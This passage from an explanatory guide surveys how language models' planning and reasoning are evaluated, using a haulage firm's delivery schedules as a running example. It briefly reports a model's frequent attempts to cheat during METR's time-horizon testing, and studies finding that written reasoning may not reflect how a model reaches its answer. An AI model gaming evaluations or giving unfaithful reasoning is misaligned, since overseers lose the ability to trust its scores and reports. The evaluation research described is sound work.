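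The same experiment compared several kinds of help, such as having the model write a program to list the reachable states or try again after analysing its earlier failures.

| Type of question | Written reasoning | Model's own program | Complete list supplied | Retry after analysing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
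| Actions that might become possible | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Actions possible now | 39.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| State after an action | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Checking a plan | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read a list of reachable states but can't produce one. The results for reachable facts support this well. A misleading list lowered accuracy by about 23 points, while irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the content of the list mattered. But the complete list didn't help with landmarks, while retries raised the landmark score by almost 12 points. Retries also raised the estimate of structural enumeration, so the evidence is mixed on whether only an outside list can improve it.

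An incomplete list lowered accuracy on reachable facts to 37%, from 55% with no list, presumably because the model treated anything missing from the list as impossible.

The study did not include the largest commercial models, and the benchmark's eight question types may have shaped the two abilities. Corrêa and colleagues show that the best models can construct plans of several hundred steps. That doesn't necessarily contradict Huang and colleagues, because a model can often find one valid plan without working out everything that is reachable.

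### Letting the model plan

The simplest ways to get a plan from a model are to ask for it directly or to have the model reason in writing first. In a *search scaffold*, software prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores the partial plans, and continues from the most promising. If the software has no reliable way to score them, the model has to judge its own unfinished plans.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared five planning procedures on 14 models. Each of its 233 tasks requires a plan of up to nine steps, using tools chosen from 26 for disaster response, such as flood prediction and damage assessment. Among the procedures, *Tree of Thoughts* keeps the best partial plan at each stage. *RAP* explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have scored well. *ReAct* alternates between brief reasoning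 and choosing the next tool.

| Model | Direct | Written reasoning | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9% | 36.1% | 50.2% | 34.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.5% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.6% | 58.8% | 41.6% | 28.8% | 38.6% |
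| Ministral-3B | 10.3% | 21.0% | 18.9% | 3.9% | 36.9% |
| Average of all 14 | 44.9% | 51.4% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 54.3% |

Every procedure is the best choice for at least one of these models. RAP gave GPT-5.4 its highest score but reduced Ministral-3B's from 10.3% to 3.9%, likely because weak models can't evaluate unfinished plans, so their errors misdirect the search. RAP also stopped too early more often than the other methods. ReAct suited the smaller models, perhaps because they had to plan only one step at a time.

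Small differences in the table mean little. Gemini solved only two more tasks with Tree of Thoughts than with written reasoning. A plan also had to match the reference answer exactly, so the scoring might have rejected workable alternatives. Longer plans were harder under every procedure. Gemini was almost perfect on one-step tasks but scored only 53% to 61% on four-step tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 22 points when it reasoned in writing. The share of its failures that began with a wrong input or output setting rose from 33% to 77%. A further test, in which the model's interface enforced the output format, indicated that writing out the reasoning interfered with the formatting, but that the reasoning itself was no worse. With such a model, the firm could request the reasoning first and the formatted schedule in a separate call.

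### Adding a formal planner or a checker

A language model can also describe the problem and leave the planning to other software. The model translates the firm's instructions into states, actions and a goal, and a conventional planner searches for a solution. The model or another program then translates the result back into ordinary language. A sound planner returns only plans that are valid under the description, but if the description omits drivers' breaks, the plan may omit them too.

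The translation is therefore the main risk. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model's programs listed the reachable states correctly for only 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly. Most of the other programs represented the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. Before trusting the planner's answers, the firm should test a translation on old schedules, including some it knows are invalid.

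The model can also write a program that solves a class of problems. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal description of a domain and asked for a Python program that would choose the actions for any problem in it. The programs solved more competition problems than conventional planners did within the same limits on time and memory. This would suit a firm that faces a similar problem every morning, because the model needs to write the program only once. The models were given a correct formal description, though, so the study doesn't show that they could have written that description from a customer's instructions.

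Another approach keeps the language model as the planner and adds an external checker. The model proposes a plan, the checker finds the first invalid step and reports why it failed, and the model revises the plan. Unlike in best-of-N sampling, each attempt can use what the checker found in the last one. For the three blocks, the checker would report that the third move failed because A was on B. The model could then swap the last two moves.

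The checker's message probably matters more than the number of retries. PlanBench-XL prompted models to keep exploring when they were about to give a wrong answer. Even with up to five such prompts, most models gained less than five points on tasks with disabled tools. The prompts showed that the answer was wrong but not which step was at fault. The haulage firm's verifier should therefore report which stop broke which constraint, and by how much.

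### Matching the remedy to the failure

The first error in a plan is the most informative, because later errors may simply follow from it.

| First sign of failure | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| A step breaks a rule that the model could have checked at the time | Write out the state after every step, or use a stronger model |
| Every step is legal, but the plan reaches a dead end | Search with a reliable checker, or use a formal planner |
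| The reasoning is right, but the final plan contains a wrong name or number | Separate the reasoning from the formatting |
| The planner's answer is valid on paper but impossible in practice | Correct the formal description |
| The model makes progress, then repeats unhelpful actions | Return to the last useful state and list the untried options |

The firm can apply this to its fourteen rejected schedules. If the first error is usually a miscalculated arrival time, a program can calculate the times while the model chooses the route. If the arithmetic is right but the last few stops no longer fit, the model is choosing early stops without accounting for the later ones they rule out. A program could then list every stop each van can still reach in time. The list must be complete, because partial lists badly misled Huang and colleagues' model.

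Ordinary routing software can easily plan routes for two vans making twelve stops. If a firm already has its constraints in a spreadsheet, it has little reason to use a language model to search for routes. A model is more useful when the constraints arrive as emails and phone notes, which it can convert into input for the routing software.

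## Measuring how reliably the ability appears

If the haulage firm keeps the language model as its planner, it needs to know how likely the model is to produce a valid schedule. One valid schedule shows only that the model can do it, so the firm has to run many attempts and measure how often the model succeeds under the test conditions. The success rate may change when orders arrive as customers' emails instead of a formatted list, or when the firm moves from a chat window to its dispatch software, so the firm also has to measure it under those conditions.

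### Succeeding every time

Pass@k rises with k because only one of the k attempts has to succeed, while all-of-k success, which researchers often write as pass^k, falls with k because every attempt has to succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt at a problem, its all-of-k success rate is p^k. A model that succeeds 90% of the time therefore succeeds on eight independent attempts in a row only 43% of the time. To succeed on all eight 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per attempt.

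Two models with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one has a 90% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth. Pass@1 is 90% for both, but all-of-8 success is 43% for the model with random failures and 90% for the one with fixed failures. Fixed failures are easier to work around because the firm can learn which days to plan by hand.

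Given n recorded attempts at a problem, of which c were correct, the usual estimate is

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula is unbiased but can be very erratic when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated conversations, describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula puts its all-of-8 success at 1/45, or 2.2%, and the paper concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. With ten trials, the formula can give only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and at that success rate its results average 17% only over many repetitions of the experiment. Estimating all-of-8 success reliably takes many more than ten trials.

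*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. To compare two settings, it runs the same tasks in both and applies McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that changed category. If a new prompt makes 12 tasks reliable and 3 others unreliable, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. The paper also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and so can detect a rise from 2 to 9 successes in 16 runs. Both settings need the same number of runs, because an agent with a 95% success rate on a task has an 81% chance of succeeding in all of 4 runs but only a 44% chance of succeeding in all of 16.

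Valid answers can also vary in ways that matter to the user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency in an agent's outcomes, in the steps it takes, and in the resources it uses. An agent that always fails has perfectly consistent outcomes, so a consistency score is useful only alongside a success rate. For the firm, inconsistent steps might give drivers an unfamiliar route every morning, and inconsistent resource use would make the daily bill hard to predict.

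### How much sixteen attempts can show

The firm's 2 successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a wide range of true rates. One standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts. With p = 0.125 and n = 16, it runs from about 4% to 36%. The wider range of 2% to 38% comes from a more cautious method, the exact binomial interval. With 20 successes in 160 attempts, the Wilson interval shrinks to between 8% and 19%.

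This calculation assumes that all attempts have the same chance of success, but the chance differs between delivery days. In the earlier example, the model succeeds in 25% of attempts on half of the days and never on the others. For this example, the table shows the standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the true 12.5%) for three ways of using 160 attempts.

| Design | Standard error |
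|---|---|
| 160 attempts on one day | 12.7 points |
| 16 attempts on each of 10 days | 4.6 points |
| 4 attempts on each of 40 days | 3.1 points |

You can't learn how the model does on other days from more attempts on the same day. The firm should spread its attempts over many days and treat each day as one unit when it calculates the interval.

High reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes without a failure.

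### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *50% time horizon*. This is the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

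P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

where σ is the function that Huang and colleagues used to turn differences into probabilities, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

On its original set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes, about a tenth as long, for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows the danger of extrapolating that far. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few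 broken ones could badly distort the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, the only tasks where retrying helps. It therefore succeeded in all six runs on roughly 33% of tasks and at least once (pass@6) on roughly 67%.

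The 80% figure for Opus 4.5 may also be less precise than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If a model succeeds about as often on 5-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, a small change in its score can move its 80% horizon a long way. For the same reason, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

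The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), included this uncertainty and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people who attempted a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more robust than any one model's figure. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

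### Newer figures and real work

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. "Can finish" presumably refers to the 50% horizon, so the tasks a model completes dependably would be much shorter.

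The same update included tasks that no program can grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records from inside AI companies show lower reliability than the benchmark does. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

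In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Naam estimates that the benchmark horizon is 33 times longer than the real-work horizon at OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. Its contractors don't know the project, and an expert who does might finish up to ten times faster, so a 16-minute job for an OpenAI researcher could be a task of over two hours on METR's scale. Unfamiliarity would not explain the whole gap, but the benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured.

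Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will be dependable on a firm's own tasks, especially when success depends on judgment. The haulage firm is in a better position than most, because a program can check its schedules.

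### One model in two harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on this benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

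Those are the best scores from each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and total costs for every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter: cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
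| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

With the Standard harness, Astra carries only its own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and it condenses the history when the conversation gets too long (*compaction*). Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest.

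OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. It had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion.

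The two harnesses serve different purposes, so neither gives the "true" score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built. The Provider Adapter's result is more useful to customers who will use those features. It is also better evidence of what Astra can do, because the harness supplies no solutions and only lets the model keep its own work. A third set-up, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

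Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the faulty comparison itself.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with people, so Astra's score of 99.9% doesn't mean that it would win 999 games in 1,000.

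The way evaluators count attempts can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the model's frequent attempts to cheat. Prompt wording can also change a score, so a reliability figure applies to one combination of model, prompt, harness and scoring rule.

### How much elicitation effort is enough

A low score may mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. Nobody can prove that no better prompt or harness exists, so evaluators set standards for how much effort testers should make.

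METR first tests a new model on a small *development set* of tasks, which it uses to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a tool the model can't call properly. It then runs the separate, larger test set and checks the results for cheating and for runs in which the model had too few tokens to finish. METR keeps the two sets separate for the same reason that the firm needs held-out days to compare prompts.

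A token budget is adequate when more tokens no longer raise the success rate. Suppose the firm's model succeeds in 8% of attempts with 4,000 tokens, 12% with 8,000 and 12.5% with 16,000. The rate has nearly stopped rising, so the token limit probably isn't holding the model back. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget tested, the firm should report it as a lower bound.

An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities also has to allow for improvements that other people make later. The example protocol in METR's guide to autonomy evaluations comes with advice on this *elicitation gap* and a list of checks on whether the results are meaningful. The protocol adds a safety margin for abilities that further work on the model could unlock, whether by the developer before its next round of tests or by someone using stolen model weights (METR, 2024).

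The size of the margin is hard to choose. A 2023 report by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as prompting, tool use and choosing among several answers. It expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to achieve the same result. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are a poor guide to how much a current model could still improve, because they came from published benchmark results for older models and developers have since built many of the techniques into their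 products.

Rules for developers base the required elicitation effort on who might use the model. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. This elicitation must match both what relevant malicious users could achieve and the tools and harness the developer expects in ordinary use. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly aims to approximate the full ability an adversary could extract, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Prompting alone may fall short of such standards, as it did in Taylor and colleagues' tests for hidden abilities.

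Any result also goes out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers replacing untrusted users with testers who are at least as capable. This becomes difficult when a developer releases a model's weights, because no test team can represent every researcher who might improve the model. The article suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the elicitation on a fixed set-up that is conservative about current conditions. An ordinary firm has a simpler version of the problem, and has reason to rerun the test whenever the model version or its software changes.

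### A report on the delivery schedules

Suppose the haulage firm now tests the model properly, making four attempts at each of 40 past delivery days. The results below are invented.

| What to report | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact model version, test date, temperature, and limit of 16,000 tokens |
| Harness | Full prompt, no tools, no memory between attempts |
| Test problems | 40 days that the firm did not use to choose the prompt |
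| Scoring | Verifier with every rule, including drivers' breaks; a dispatcher read 20 accepted schedules and found no errors |
| Single-attempt success | 20 of 160, or 12.5%; 95% interval about 6% to 19%, with each day as one unit |
| At least one success in four | 14 of 40 days, or 35% |
| Success in all four | 0 of 40 days |
| Changed setting | 9 of 160, or 5.6%, when the same orders arrived as customers' emails |
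| Elicitation effort | Eight prompts and three token budgets, compared on separate days; the largest budget added almost nothing |
| Complete system | A valid schedule on 29 of 40 days, with up to 32 attempts and the verifier |

The drop with emails suggests the model loses or misreads some constraints before it starts to plan. The firm could test this by having the model convert each email into a list and checking the list against the order.

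The last row, which matters most for planning, shows that the complete system succeeded on 72.5% of days. That is far below the almost 99% that 32 attempts would give if every day were equally hard. The firm would therefore need a dispatcher or routing software to take over on more than one morning in a five-day week, on average.

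## Controlling how the model reasons

The haulage firm may also care how the model arrives at a schedule. Shorter reasoning costs less, and a dispatcher who has to take over needs the reasoning in a language and layout they can read. To get either, the firm can change the model's settings, put instructions in the prompt, train the model, or alter its activations.

### Effort settings and length limits

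Many reasoning models have an *effort setting*, with levels such as low, medium and high, which makes the model reason more or less without fixing the number of tokens. A token limit is stricter, because the software stops the model when it reaches the limit. If that happens during the reasoning, the firm may get no schedule.

Running a model at lower effort can be more expensive. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost more to run at low effort than at maximum effort, presumably because it wasted more moves when it reasoned less about each one.

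A model can also learn to reason briefly. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning on a small distilled DeepSeek model and gave no reward to attempts that exceeded a length limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model's average score on mathematics tests fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. The score hardly changed with a limit of 2,000 tokens and rose to 39.8% with 8,000.

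Some models let the user switch thinking off, but this often just moves the reasoning into the answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking off or at its minimum and had another model judge whether the text still contained a reasoning step. They then added an instruction to answer without any reasoning. In a separate test on four of the models, the software wrote the start of the answer so that the model had to commit immediately.

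| Type of question | Visible reasoning, thinking off | Visible reasoning, with the added instruction | Accuracy, thinking off (four models) | Accuracy when forced to commit (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

On open-ended questions, the added instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The type of answer requested affects how often the model reasons visibly, even when the question stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 87% of its answers to the original questions, 37% when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself.

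A delivery schedule is an open-ended answer, so the firm should expect some reasoning in the output and write its software to find the schedule that follows. These results also matter for measuring unwritten reasoning, because a model with thinking switched off may still write out its steps.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user might ask a model to reason in Spanish, in fewer than 80 words or in a structured format. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions with instructions of this kind. On average, the models followed the instruction 57.3% of the time when it applied to the final answer, but only 15.6% of the time when it applied to the reasoning. The largest Qwen model did best on both, at 78.7% and 25.0%.

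Even some of these successes may be accidental. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that a model would meet it 20% of the time without instruction. They chose the required language at random from seven, including English, so a model that always reasoned in English would comply about 14% of the time. The language instruction was still the easiest to follow. DeepSeek-R1 followed it every time, and every model followed it more than 27% of the time. None of the six models ever followed an instruction to reason in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, although GPT-OSS-120B put 75% of its final answers in JSON when asked.

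Newer models vary widely in how well they follow instructions about their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested models on eight such instructions, including numbering every sentence and avoiding a particular word. GLM-5.2 scored 50% for compliance, Qwen3-32B 7.8% and OLMo-3.1-32B 2.9%. In more than 63% of the responses that scored below half, the model broke the instruction with its first token. Part of the problem is that Qwen and OLMo nearly always started their reasoning with "Okay", which already violates an instruction to write in capitals.

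The haulage firm should therefore ask the model to include anything the firm depends on in the final answer. If the dispatcher needs an arrival time and a reason for each stop, the firm can request a table with both, and a program can check that every row is there.

### How reasoning can weaken instruction-following

Reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about the answer. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only dropped from 90.6% to 90.2%. Other strong models lost more, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fell from 86.5% to 79.5%.

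Fu and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to reason. They added one to three requirements, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of their 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement in only 50.7% of its answers. They also trained several models, which gives better evidence about the cause than comparing models from different developers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

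| Training | Met every requirement | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The other models changed less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 9.8% to about 8%, a difference of roughly seven prompts out of 420. The size of the harm therefore depends on the starting model, since the scores of models that already failed to follow most requirements could not fall much further.

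One proposed cause is that a long chain of thought separates the instruction from the answer, so the model may pay less attention to the instruction by the time it answers. Li and colleagues found that models attended less to the words stating each requirement after step-by-step reasoning. When Fu and colleagues lengthened one model's reasoning by budget forcing, the method from the s1 project, its compliance fell steadily. This is stronger evidence than the fact that longer answers break more rules, since models also write more on harder problems.

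Fu and colleagues then repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B met all of them in 59.3% of its answers, up from 43.8%, but its mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Fu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. Repeating a requirement also emphasises it, so the experiment doesn't show that distance alone was responsible.

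Li and colleagues also read the answers to find out what went wrong. Some models planned the content carefully but did not keep to a simple length limit. Others added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Reasoning did help models meet some requirements, including producing valid JSON and using a letter an exact number of times.

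Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% on IFEval without reasoning and 57.7% with it. Having the model review its own draft raised the score with reasoning to 74.3%, but the same review often lowered scores on a second benchmark with more complicated instructions. A small classifier that decided whether each prompt needed reasoning improved scores more consistently. The haulage firm always needs the reasoning, so it would do better to check the requirements with its verifier.

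### Training that repairs it

Developers can train a model to reason and then reward it for following instructions. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes 90 steps of such instruction training on a model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning and programming. The model's score rose by 4 points to 94.5 on IFEval and by 14 points to 77.8 on IFBench, both of which test formatting requirements. It gained 3.2 points on graduate-level science questions and lost 1.2 on the 2025 AIME, so the training did not noticeably harm its reasoning.

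The same training brought smaller improvements when it started from a version of the model that had not gone through the reasoning stage. *Rufus-Air* suggests that a model has to reason about complicated instructions to satisfy them all. If so, training on reasoning alone can make a model neglect instructions, but the ability it builds also makes it easier for the model to learn to follow them.

Other methods do without a stronger model or a full round of training. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoning model's own internal signals to reward it, and reports better instruction-following with no loss of reasoning. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines the parameters of existing models without gradient-based training, while preserving the reasoning model's format.

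Teaching models to follow instructions about their reasoning has proved harder. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of reasoning that followed such instructions, and its compliance rose only from 11% to 27%.

### Steering the activations

*Activation steering* bypasses the prompt and changes the model's hidden states as it writes. Suppose the firm wants the model to recheck arrival times more often. It could collect passages in which the model rechecks and similar ones in which it doesn't, then record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

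v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

During generation, a program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + c × v

where c sets the strength. With only two numbers per activation, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) would give a vector of (2, −1). At c = 0.5, an activation of (1, 3) would become (2, 2.5). Real activations contain thousands of numbers.

The vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of passages. If the model mostly rechecks near the end of a schedule, the vector will partly represent being near the end, and adding it might make the model finish early.

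Steering by a fixed amount can also work on one input and fail on another. Suppose a behaviour appears only above a threshold, as in Le and colleagues' grafting experiments. If the threshold is 5, adding 2 is enough for an activation that starts at 4 but not for one that starts at 1. The firm would have to compare results day by day, because an average improvement can hide days on which steering did nothing or made the schedule worse.

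Edits designed for a single problem also have limited influence. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason by feeding hidden vectors back in as input instead of writing words. When they made small changes to an early vector to favour a chosen answer, the final answer changed in only 22% to 24% of cases. Some of the other answers may have needed no change, so the remaining cases were not necessarily all failures.

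Steering can have serious side effects. Random vectors lowered accuracy in Venhoff and colleagues' control tests, and even a vector with the right meaning can do harm if applied at the wrong moment. Steering a model to recheck everything could distract it from correct work, as forcing it to write "Wait" did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

There is little reason to expect steering to beat a good prompt. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered some hidden abilities that a steering vector did not. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites a more favourable experiment, in which strengthening a few internal features improved reasoning without a step-by-step prompt. In larger models, the improvement was nearly as large as with the prompt, and the outputs were shorter. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which a chat service normally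 doesn't provide, so the haulage firm should start with the prompt.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Telling the model to recheck its arrival times will improve the schedule only if the model uses what it writes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a chain of thought *faithful* when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. This is separate from whether the steps are correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines school mathematics problems for which a program can check every written step, and finds that correct answers can come with invalid reasoning.

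One test cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this into a score:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

Here T is the length of the reasoning in tokens, p(k) is the probability the model assigns to its final answer given only the first k tokens, and p(T) is the probability given all of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two probabilities are. If the probability is 90% before the model writes anything and stays there, the score is zero. If it is 10% for the first half of the tokens and 90% for the rest, the score is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms).

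Their second measure, *sufficiency*, is whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then have another model work it out once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

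To test whether the model needed to reason, they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this copy scored about 5 points higher on average than the one that reasoned. Where either measure had ended high, it scored 18 points lower. An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so if the model can find that answer without written steps, the reward does not keep the steps useful.

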